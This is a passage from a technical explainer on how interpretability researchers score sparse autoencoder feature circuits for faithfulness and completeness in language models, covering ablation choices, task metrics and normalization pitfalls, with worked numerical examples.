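# Faithfulness and completeness as tests of whether sparse autoencoder features are sufficient and necessary for a task

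## Sparse autoencoder features, circuits and the tasks used to test them

Faithfulness and completeness are two scores for judging explanations of how a language model does a task. Researchers who offer such an explanation name a small set of the model's internal parts, a circuit, and claim that this set does the work. To measure faithfulness they keep the set and switch off the rest of the model, which tests whether the set is sufficient. To measure completeness they switch off the set and keep the rest, which tests whether it is necessary. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed criteria under both names for a circuit of attention heads. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, adapted them to circuits whose parts are features from sparse autoencoders. Necessity and sufficiency are still the usual standard for circuits,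 according to Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*

### Activations and the residual stream

The language models in question are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. At each token position, a transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) that each layer updates in turn. Circuit research generally describes this process in the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between token positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. At any depth, the residual stream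 is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier blocks have added.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. The intermediate vectors the model computes are its activations. The ones relevant here are attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream.

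### The sparse autoencoder decomposition

The simplest way to take an activation apart is to look at its coordinates, or neurons, one by one. Often this does not get far. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets its own direction, that is, its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to recover such directions from the activations of a finished language model. It rewrites an activation x as

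x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature, a fixed direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) is its activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present on this input. The bias b is a vector that is the same for every input. The sum and the bias together are the SAE's reconstruction of x, and the SAE error ε(x) is x minus this reconstruction.

In the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder computes feature activations by subtracting a bias from x, multiplying the result by a learned matrix, adding a second bias, and setting every negative number to zero. Training minimizes both the reconstruction error and the total of the feature activations. Penalizing the total makes the autoencoder sparse by pushing most feature activations to zero on any given input. Marks and colleagues gave each of their SAEs 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, but in the residual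 stream an average of only 54 to 108 features were active, depending on the layer. The SAE errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, which is enough to affect what a circuit of features can explain.

For example, suppose the input is the two-dimensional vector x = (3.1, 1.9), the bias is zero, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder gives these features activations of 3, 2 and 0, the reconstruction is (3, 2) and the SAE error is (0.1, −0.1). The third feature is in the dictionary but inactive on this input.

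### Nodes, circuits and complements

The two sides of the equation are equal because ε(x) is defined as the remainder. A researcher can therefore stop the model at some activation, compute the features and the error, and pass their sum to the later layers without changing the output. Every fᵢ(x), as well as ε(x), is then a separate quantity in the computation that the researcher can hold fixed, replace or differentiate. Marks and colleagues do this for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters.

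The model then becomes a computation graph whose nodes are features and SAE errors, with edges from each node to the later nodes it influences. When all prompts follow one template, so that the second token is always the subject, for example, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes. In ordinary text, positions have no fixed role, so Marks and colleagues sum a feature's effects over all positions and count it as one node. A feature node holds a single number, while an error node holds a vector that has as many coordinates as the activation and has no known interpretation.

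A circuit C is a part of this graph that the researcher hypothesizes carries out a particular task in the full model M. The complement M\C contains the nodes not in C, and the empty circuit ∅ is the model with every node switched off. Switching off a node usually means replacing its activation with its average over a reference dataset, which is called mean ablation. Marks and colleagues select edges as well as nodes and use the edges to describe how the circuit works, but the two scores in their definition depend only on which nodes are in C.

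Circuits can also be built from units other than SAE features. In the circuit of Wang and colleagues, the nodes are attention heads at particular token positions, and other researchers use individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that well-chosen neurons give circuits as small as features do. The same scores apply to all these circuits, so researchers can compare them.

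### Two standard tasks

A circuit is defined for a particular task, and researchers prefer tasks with one clearly right and one clearly wrong answer. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong answer is "John", the subject. A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. IOI has since become one of the most studied tasks in the field, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes 40,000 instances of it.

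Most tests of SAE feature circuits use subject-verb agreement. The model receives the beginning of a sentence and has to predict a verb that matches the subject in number (singular or plural). Marks and colleagues use four forms of the task. Each prompt has a partner that differs only in the subject's number, which swaps the correct and incorrect verbs.

| Form | Prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb | Partner prompt |
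|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is | The parent |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes | The athlete that the manager |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do | The athletes that the managers like |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has | The secretary near the cars |

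The verb comes directly after its subject in the simple form and within a relative clause, but a second noun separates them in the other two forms. Linguists call this noun an attractor, because a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose the wrong verb form whenever the two nouns differed in number. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, it would continue with "do" instead of "does".

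The prompts go back to Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), who tested six sentence structures on GPT-2 models of several sizes in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. Phrases with an attractor weakened the models' preference for the right verb, but one or two adverbs between subject and verb did not, so distance alone cannot explain the difficulty. They also concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one active only when subject and verb are adjacent. A circuit that suffices for the simple form may therefore not suffice for the others, which is a good reason to score the four forms separately before averaging them.

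Arora and colleagues call the four-part suite a standard benchmark. As in the earlier work, they choose the nodes on 300 pairs of prompts for each form and compute the scores on 40 other pairs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses subject-verb agreement, outside this suite, to test sets of 50 SAE features on 32,000 prompts. In one version, the subject changes number. In another, which is a useful control, only the other noun changes number, so the correct verb stays the same.

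### The logit difference

Both scores need a task metric m, a number for how well the model does the task. The usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library, gives real values for GPT-2 small on an IOI prompt in which John hands over a bottle of milk. The logit for "Mary" is 18.09 and the logit for "John" is 15.35, so

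m = 18.09 − 15.35 = 2.74

A positive logit difference means that the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, zero means that the two are equally likely, and a negative value means that the wrong answer is more likely. Raising e to the power of the logit difference gives the ratio of the two probabilities. Here the ratio is about 15, as the model gives "Mary" a probability of 70.07% and "John" 4.54%. Subtracting log probabilities instead of logits, as Marks and colleagues do, gives the same result, because the two scales differ by a constant that is the same for every token and cancels out.

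The logit difference varies a lot between prompts, and the scores use its average. On the eight prompts in the rest of the tutorial, it ranges from 1.72 to 5.77, with an average of 3.55. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found an average of 3.56, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The tutorial also runs each sentence twice, with the roles of the two names reversed, to cancel out GPT-2 small's preference for some names. One bias term in the model's last layer raises "John" by a full point relative to "Mary" whatever the sentence.

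Plain accuracy changes only when an intervention flips the answer, whereas the logit difference also falls when the right answer's lead shrinks. It also isolates the choice between the two candidates. In the tutorial's example, the second most likely continuation is "the", which is grammatical but has nothing to do with working out who receives the milk. But because m ignores other tokens, it might not change if switching off part of the model made "the" more likely than either name. Mueller and colleagues concede that no choice of m is perfect and point out that the metric partly defines the task.

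### How researchers choose the nodes

Researchers choose the nodes in a circuit by estimating each node's indirect effect on m. In activation patching, the direct method, they run the model on a clean prompt, "The teacher", and on its partner, "The teachers". They then rerun the clean prompt with one node a set to its value from the partner prompt, and let the later layers recompute. The indirect effect is m after this replacement minus m before it. If the logit difference between "is" and "are" drops from 3 to 1, the effect is −2, and the node evidently carries information about the subject's number. Activation patching needs a separate run for every node, which is too slow for a graph with many thousands of features. Attribution patching instead estimates the effects of all nodes from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each node's activation by the slope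 of m with respect to that activation. With a slope of 0.5 and an activation that falls from 4 to 0, the estimate is again −2. This linear estimate can be poor where m does not change linearly with the activation, and Marks and colleagues found that it understates effects in the earliest layers. They therefore use integrated gradients, which take the slope at ten points between the two activation values. *RelP* (2025) applies a newer alternative, relevance patching, to agreement circuits. This method modifies the backward pass and needs to run it only once. With any of these methods, the circuit consists of the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold in absolute size, so it can include nodes that push the model towards the wrong verb.

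Such a ranking gives only a candidate circuit. It measures each node's effect separately, with the rest of the model intact, so it cannot show that the top fifty nodes do the task together. A node with a small effect may still contribute, because another node may compensate when it is changed. Estimates from different methods also differ. Li and Subramani built circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks and five models, once with a version of integrated gradients and once with relevance patching. For the same task, on average only about 23% of the nodes found by either method were found by both.

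Even a well-studied circuit can omit part of the mechanism. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces agreement in Pythia-1B, a larger relative of Pythia-70M, largely to a single attention head. It expressly does not claim that the resulting circuit is the complete mechanism, because a second head and some neurons that respond to prepositions also carry part of the signal. A researcher with a candidate set of features therefore has to test both whether the model can do the task with only those features and whether it fails without them.

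## What mean ablation removes and what it leaves in place

Switching a node off always means giving it another value, since the later layers need some number to compute with. Even deleting a node amounts to setting it to zero. The replacement value determines which information the test removes, and therefore what a circuit has to do to pass it.

### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a reference dataset, runs the unmodified model on every prompt in it, and stores the average of each node. For an SAE error, this means the average of each coordinate. The researcher then runs the model on a test prompt and overwrites the nodes to be ablated with their stored averages. The later layers compute as usual, but from the altered activation, so nodes that nobody has overwritten can change as well. Arora and colleagues define the output of a circuit C on a prompt x in this way:

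C(x) = M(x; do(v = 𝔼[v(d)]) for every node v outside C)

Here 𝔼[v(d)] is the average of v over the prompts d in the reference dataset. The "do" notation, from causal inference, marks a value that the researcher sets in place of the one the model would have computed. To ablate the circuit and keep its complement, the researcher overwrites the nodes inside C instead.

When prompts follow a template, each token position can have its own average. In "The athlete that the managers like", the second token is the subject and the fifth is the attractor, and a single average for both would mix up their grammatical number. Marks and colleagues therefore use position-specific averages. Wang and colleagues also average only over sentences from the same template, because a given position can hold a verb in one of their 15 templates and a conjunction in another. Other researchers pool all positions. For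 example, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for backup attention heads in GPT-2 small, takes one average per head over every token of 96 IOI prompts. Pooling is simpler and works for ordinary text too, but it also removes whatever distinguishes one position from the next.

### Ablating every feature at once

Averaging is linear, so it passes through the SAE equation term by term. With a bar for the average over the reference dataset,

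x̄ = Σᵢ f̄ᵢ vᵢ + b + ε̄

Averaging leaves the directions vᵢ and the bias b unchanged because they are the same for every prompt. The right-hand side is the activation that results from setting every feature and the SAE error to their means. Ablating all the nodes at a location therefore has the same effect as replacing the whole activation with its mean, however well the SAE reconstructs it. Setting each coordinate of the activation to its mean also has this effect, so a circuit of features and a circuit of neurons at the same location have the same fully ablated state, provided that the means are computed over the same reference dataset and positions are treated the same way.

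The equation also shows what a kept feature contributes. If the researcher keeps a set K of features and ablates all the others along with the error, the later layers receive

x′ = x̄ + Σᵢ∈K (fᵢ(x) − f̄ᵢ) vᵢ

Each kept feature adds only its deviation from its own average. If a feature has the same activation on every prompt, the deviation is zero and x′ is the same whether or not the feature is in K. But when the researcher has also ablated nodes in earlier layers, fᵢ(x) comes from a disturbed activation, and a normally constant feature may drift from its usual value. Leaving the feature out of the circuit prevents this because ablation holds it at that value, so a circuit can depend on a constant feature without containing it.

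### A worked example

Suppose that half the prompts in an agreement dataset have a plural subject and half have a singular one. A plural feature has an activation of 6 on plural prompts and 0 on singular ones, and a singular feature does the reverse, so each has a mean activation of 3. Suppose also that the later layers compare the two features, so that the correct verb's logit minus the incorrect verb's logit equals the matching feature's activation minus the other feature's. The table gives the activations as (plural, singular).

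| Intervention | Plural prompts | Singular prompts | Lead on plural prompts | Lead on singular prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | 6 | 6 |
| Both features set to their mean | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Only the plural feature set to its mean | (3, 0) | (3, 6) | 3 | 3 |
| Only the plural feature set to zero | (0, 0) | (0, 6) | 0 | 6 |

With both features at their mean, the model can no longer distinguish singular from plural, as intended. But it now receives the activations (3, 3) on every prompt, which no prompt in the dataset produces. This would do no harm if the later layers only subtracted one activation from the other, but real layers are not linear. For example, a later neuron might subtract 4 from the plural feature's activation and set negative results to zero. Its output would average 1 across the original prompts, with 2 on plural prompts and 0 on singular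 ones, but would be 0 on every prompt after the ablation. Another neuron might be active only when both features exceed 2, making it inactive on every original prompt and active on every ablated one. A drop in the logit difference can therefore reflect both the loss of information about number and the model's response to a combination of activations it does not normally receive.

The last two rows show that zero and mean ablation of the same feature affect different prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write each intervention as a vector added to the activation, with the SAE error left unchanged. If a feature has activation f, direction v and reference value r, zero ablation adds −f v and mean ablation adds (r − f) v. Where the feature is inactive, f is 0, so zero ablation changes nothing while mean ablation adds r v. In the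 example, mean ablation therefore adds a plural signal of 3 to singular prompts. Mean ablation halves the lead on every prompt, while zero ablation removes it entirely on half of them. The average lead is 3 in both rows, so a score based on averages does not distinguish the two interventions.

The mean that ablation leaves in place matters more for SAE features than for attention heads, because most features are inactive on most inputs. Mean-ablating a large complement makes every feature in it that was active anywhere in the reference dataset at that position slightly active on every prompt, so the resulting activation is no longer sparse.

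### What the reference dataset preserves

Mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference dataset and keeps information that is constant across it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a head that outputs a name. Its average output no longer indicates which name, but it still indicates that the head is outputting a name.

For this reason, they averaged over sentences that fill the IOI templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences keep the grammar of the originals but have no duplicate name and no single plausible recipient. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have retained the signal that a name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to detect.

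Marks and colleagues average over the agreement prompts themselves rather than a separate reference dataset, so ablation leaves in place anything these prompts have in common. They acknowledge this when they describe the fully ablated model as having information about the task but not about specific inputs. For example, a feature that signals that a verb comes next might have an activation of 5 on the last token of every prompt. Its average would also be 5, so ablation would not change the activation. The test would make the feature look unnecessary even if the model could not choose between "is" and "are" without it.

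The usual way of choosing nodes also misses features that are equally active on a prompt and its partner, because their attribution scores are exactly zero. Li and Subramani chose their feature circuits from the features with nonzero scores, which numbered only about 10,700 to 31,100 per example.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the claim. A circuit that passes the test with averages over agreement prompts may well explain how the model chooses between singular and plural when it is about to produce a verb. To claim that the features are enough to produce the right verb at all, a researcher would need a wider reference dataset, such as ordinary text, in which the next word is often not a verb. A narrower reference dataset leaves more information in place. At the extreme, the reference is a single prompt that differs from the original by one word, which leaves nearly everything else in place.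 *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that mean ablation leads to much more complete circuits than patching in activations from another prompt.

The same paper lists objections to mean ablation from the developers of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs. They argue that mean ablation can push the model outside its normal range, affect performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model depends on. The paper still uses mean ablation, partly because even one of causal scrubbing's two requirements proved much harder to satisfy.

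### Zero ablation

Setting a node to zero needs no reference dataset, and it also removes information that is constant across inputs. It would switch off the feature that signals an upcoming verb. The logit difference would fall if the model needed that feature to choose between the two verb forms. If the feature only raised the logits of both forms by the same amount, the logit difference would not change, even though the model might no longer produce a verb.

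Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. Later nodes may depend on a node's average output as a built-in bias, and zero ablation gave noisy results in their experiments. The objection is strong for attention heads, which hardly ever output exactly zero. It is weaker for an individual SAE feature, because zero is the feature's normal value on most inputs and means the feature is absent. But it still applies to features that are active on every prompt, and to large sets of features. If all features are set to zero, the later layers receive only b + ε(x), which can be far from any normal activation.

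Researchers still use zero ablation for features. Li and Subramani set the ablated features to zero and leave the SAE error at its original value, in SAEs with about 100 active features per token. Arora and colleagues use mean ablation for their main results and report zero ablation separately, noting that zeros may produce activations outside the model's normal range. When there is no partner prompt, they use both values in one experiment. They choose nodes by estimating the effect of setting each one to zero, then score the circuit with mean ablation. A feature that is strongly active on every prompt can therefore rank high during selection but make no difference to the circuit's score.

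Zero ablation can also make a set of nodes look better than it is. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies attention heads that language models use for low-resource languages, found that faithfulness varied more with zero ablation than with mean ablation. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a comparison set of heads labelled "Near-zero" retained much of the model's accuracy when all other heads were zeroed, yet removing that set did far less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed some that interfered with the answer, or that several heads do the same work.

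### Resample ablation

Resample ablation replaces a node's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen prompt. Its main advantage is that the model does produce this value. If the researcher replaces all the nodes at a location together, the whole activation is one that occurs naturally. In the worked example, the later layers would receive (6, 0) or (0, 6), never (3, 3).

The disadvantage is that a natural activation carries information about the wrong prompt. If both features take their values from a random other prompt, the right verb's lead is 6 when the two subjects have the same number and −6 when they do not. The average is zero, as with mean ablation, but single results vary widely, so the researcher needs many draws. If the values always come from the partner prompt, the lead is −6 every time, because those values are clear evidence for the wrong verb. When the researcher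 replaces only some of the nodes at a location, the new values can also conflict with those that remain.

Some researchers make use of the information a replacement can carry. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long sequences of two symbols and measured how the balance between them shifted the model's preference between two answer words. They then set the outputs of selected attention heads to zero and measured how much of the shift disappeared. In a second test, they inserted the heads' average outputs from prompts with the opposite balance and measured how much of the shift this recreated. They require both tests because a drop after zeroing may only mean that the intervention disrupted the model. Disruption is a much less likely explanation if inserting the opposite average also moves the preference by the right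 amount in the right direction.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt, which is what the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts it in a state it never encountered in training. Their method searches for the constant that does the least damage:

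a* = argminₐ 𝔼[L(Mₐ(x), M(x))]

Here Mₐ(x) is the model's output with the component fixed at a, and the loss L measures how far this output is from that of the intact model. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average loss than a*. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its loss is an average of their losses, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Any additional loss under zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing, since a* contains no more information about the prompt than those replacements do.

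By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of the damage. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Mean ablation is the best of the three older methods, but about two thirds of the damage it does for a typical component does not come from missing information. For circuits of 1,000 edges, with a separate search for each method, the gap between circuit and model was 62% smaller under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% smaller than under resample ablation. Part of this advantage is built in, because the researchers train the constants to minimize the same gap they report.

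Optimal ablation also takes a lot of computation. There is no formula for a*, so researchers have to find it by gradient descent. In principle, every candidate circuit needs its own constants, because the best constant for one node depends on which other nodes are ablated. Mueller and colleagues simplify this in their benchmark by training one vector per component in advance, starting from the task average, for up to 1,000 steps. They also minimize the loss on the task's correct tokens, whereas Li and Janson compare the output with the intact model's predictions. SAE features could require tens of thousands of constants. Optimal ablation also does not solve the problem of constant information. If a feature signals an upcoming verb on every prompt, the constant that does the least damage will usually be close to the feature's normal value, so the feature still looks unnecessary.

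### How the choice moved published scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how far these decisions had affected earlier results. They list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit:

- the size of the units, from whole layers to sparse features
- whether to ablate nodes, the edges between them or entire paths through the model
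- the replacement value
- whether to ablate at all token positions or only at those outside the circuit
- whether to damage a run on the original prompt or to repair a run on a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on its complement

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues' main test case was the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, which had retained 87% of the full model's logit difference. This percentage is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's, and it is not rescaled so that an empty circuit scores zero. It rose substantially when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes. Resample ablation gave lower percentages than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the percentage.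 The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

Even minor details affected the percentage. It rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the averages, and Wang and colleagues had only about seven per template. It also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.75, or 91%. Dividing first gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first gave substantially higher values. Results on individual prompts varied widely, with some outliers reaching tens of thousands of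 percent, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves quite unlike the model.

A second circuit shows how the replacement value affects the accuracy of a model that has lost all relevant information. The task is to name a famous athlete's sport from three possible answers. Mean ablation of the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing. Resample ablation gave 0%, because the replacement always came from an athlete in a different sport and pointed to a wrong answer.

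Miller and colleagues also used tiny transformers compiled from a known program, so they knew the correct circuit. One of these models computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. The only information the program uses from one of the model's edges is each token's position, which is the same for all inputs. The edge therefore looks unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves this information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Three algorithms for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this model because earlier researchers ran them with resample ablation but compared the results to a circuit that is correct under zero ablation. When the same ablation was used for both the algorithms and the reference circuit, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task.

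These experiments concern attention heads, MLP blocks and edges, and later work on heads gives mixed evidence on how much the replacement method matters. *Conditional Co-Ablation* computed its ranking of heads using zeros, averages, resampled activations and random noise as replacements. The ranking's score stayed between 0.941 and 0.974, while a simpler ranking that ablates one head at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753. Li and colleagues tried eight replacement rules on their sets of heads. The share of the effect that ablating these heads could remove never fell below 0.81 in the most robust of four symbol orders, but it fell to 0.52 in the least robust. A good ranking of nodes may therefore change less with the replacement method than effect sizes do, and faithfulness and completeness both depend on effect sizes.

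### A disagreement about one SAE feature

The choice between zero and mean ablation can even reverse a finding about SAE features. In May 2026, an independent researcher trained an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and chose a feature that activates when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. To find out which attention head drives the feature, the researcher ablated that layer's heads one by one on 2,000 artificial sequences, each ending with a token that had appeared earlier in the sequence. The table shows how much the feature's activation changed for four of the heads.

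| Ablated head | Set to zero | Set to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

The zero-ablation results suggest a simple circuit in which head 3 drives the feature, but no head reduces the feature when mean-ablated. The two methods do agree on a second feature, which responds to parallel phrasing and fell by about 30% under both when the researcher ablated head 6.

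The researcher attributes the 57% drop to the model's reaction to an abnormal input, because a head never outputs exactly zero in training. The researcher advises others to check any such result with mean ablation. The evidence is limited to one model, one layer and one SAE size. The qualitative result held for three SAEs trained from different random seeds, but the percentages come from a single run. The researcher did not test resample ablation or natural text, and notes that the mean-ablation result could mean either that many heads contribute a little or that other heads take over when one is missing.

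The reference dataset could also explain why the feature remained active. The averages came from the same sequences, all of which contain a repeated token. If head 3 signals the repetition in much the same way each time, its average output preserves at least part of that signal, and the feature would remain active even if head 3 drove it. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over sentences without a duplicated name. Averaging over sequences without a repeated token would do the same here. If the feature's activation then fell sharply, head 3 would probably be its source.

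## Faithfulness as a test of sufficiency

Once a researcher has chosen a replacement value, they test sufficiency by ablating every node outside the circuit, running the model on the task prompts, and comparing the average task metric with the intact model's. There are several ways to turn this comparison into a score, and they can give quite different results for the same circuit.

### The gap between circuit and model

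Wang and colleagues write F(M) for the full model's average logit difference on IOI prompts, and F(C) for the average that remains when they mean-ablate all attention heads outside the circuit C. Their measure of faithfulness is the distance between the two,

|F(M) − F(C)|

which should be close to zero. For their circuit of 26 heads it was 0.46. Since F(M) is 3.56, the circuit loses 13% of the model's logit difference and retains 87%. This is a strong result for a set that covers only 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. But Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs intact, and the model cannot do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only in combination with the MLPs.

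A gap in logits is also hard to compare across tasks. A gap of 0.46 is small when the right answer leads by 3.56 on average, but it would be nearly the whole lead if the average were 0.5. Expressing the gap as a percentage of the average lead solves this problem, but this relies on the assumption that a model with no information about the prompt would score zero, which is not always true.

### The normalized score

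Marks and colleagues therefore measure performance relative to the empty circuit:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average of the task metric for the intact model, m(C) is the average with all nodes outside C set to their means, and m(∅) is the average for the empty circuit, with every node set to its mean. The numerator is the circuit's improvement over the empty circuit, and the denominator is the full model's improvement over it. A score of 0 means the circuit's average equals the empty circuit's, and a score of 1 means it equals the full model's. A negative score means the model would do better with the circuit ablated too.

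Suppose the full model has an average logit difference of 4.0, the empty circuit 0.5, and the circuit 3.3. Then

faithfulness(C) = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80

The plain ratio, 3.3 / 4.0 = 0.825, is close to the normalized score. But it would also give the empty circuit a score of 0.125, and this problem grows with the baseline. If m(∅) were 3.0, the empty circuit would have a plain ratio of 0.75 without using any information about the prompt. The circuit's normalized score would be only 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.30.

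The full model always scores 1, so a faithfulness score means little without the size of the circuit. The score also depends on the layer where ablation begins. Marks and colleagues found that nodes in the earliest layers mostly respond to specific tokens, and these tokens may not appear in both the prompts used to choose the circuit and the prompts used to test it. They therefore measure faithfulness from layer 2 onwards.

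### When the empty circuit scores zero

A model with every node at its mean can still prefer one answer. Suppose the ablation cuts every path by which the prompt could influence the output, so that the logits are the same for every prompt. Let c be the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is". The metric is then c on prompts with a plural subject and −c on prompts with a singular one. If a share p of the prompts is plural, the average is

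m(∅) = p·c − (1 − p)·c = (2p − 1)·c

If half the prompts are plural and half are singular, p is ½ and m(∅) is zero, however strong the preference is. If there are three singular prompts for every plural one and the preference for "is" is one logit, m(∅) is 0.5, as in the worked example. It is above zero only because "is" is the correct verb for most of the prompts.

On a balanced set, the normalized score reduces to m(C) / m(M). The IOI prompts are balanced because their names are random, so any name is as likely to be the subject as the indirect object. A fixed preference for certain names therefore averages out, and the 87% that Wang and colleagues report should be close to a normalized score.

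The argument fails if the replacement values carry information about an answer. For example, *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which traces refusal and flattery in language models, replaces activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted prompt, so the baseline is the model's performance on that prompt. If the corrupted prompt calls for the opposite answer, a model with a logit difference of 4 on the original prompt might have a baseline of −4. A circuit with a logit difference of 0, which cannot choose between the answers, would then have a faithfulness of (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5. With mean ablation on a balanced set, the same circuit would have a faithfulness of 0.

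The baseline also has to ablate exactly the nodes that were candidates for the circuit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) scores circuits of MLP neurons while keeping all attention heads and every neuron before layer 16, but its baseline ablates all heads and neurons. A circuit with no selected neurons could therefore score well above zero, because the heads and earlier neurons would still be active. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) avoids this problem by normalizing with the effect of patching all candidate nodes.

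### Small denominators and sampling noise

The score is divided by m(M) − m(∅), so it becomes unreliable when the full model does hardly better than the empty circuit. An error of 0.1 in m(C) changes the score by about 0.03 when the denominator is 3.5, but by 0.5 when the denominator is 0.2.

Wu and Barez (2025) ran into this problem in *Query Circuits* when they looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single multiple-choice question. Their metric is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones, and their baseline is the model's performance on a corrupted version of the question. The table shows three of their circuits in a small Llama model, with an alternative score they propose, Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), in the last column.

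| Question | Full model | Baseline | Circuit | Normalized score | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, a difference of 0.14 between circuit and model gives a score of 2.15 because the denominator is only about 0.12. On question 2, the model does better on the corrupted question than on the original, so the denominator is negative. The circuit does worse than the model on this question, but it gets a score of 1.32, which would normally mean it does better.

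NDF starts from the distance between circuit and model:

NDF(C) = 1 − min( |m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(∅)| , 1 )

For a normalized score s between 0 and 1, NDF equals s, so the worked example still gets 0.80. Between 1 and 2 it is 2 − s, and everywhere else it is 0. It penalizes a circuit equally for exceeding the model and for falling short of it, and one odd question can no longer dominate an average. But NDF has the same denominator, so when the model barely does the task, even a small deviation can still reduce the score to 0. It is safer to report m(M) and m(∅) alongside the score, and to be wary of any task on which they are close.

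Scores also vary with the choice of test prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated this variation by repeatedly resampling test sets of 200 prompts and scoring the same circuit on two samples. For a typical version of a task, 95% of the differences between the two scores were below 5.6 percentage points. Sampling noise usually shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so with 50 prompts the figure would be about 11 points. The agreement suite has only 40 test pairs for each form, so a gap of a few points between two circuits on one form may well be noise.

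### Scores above 1

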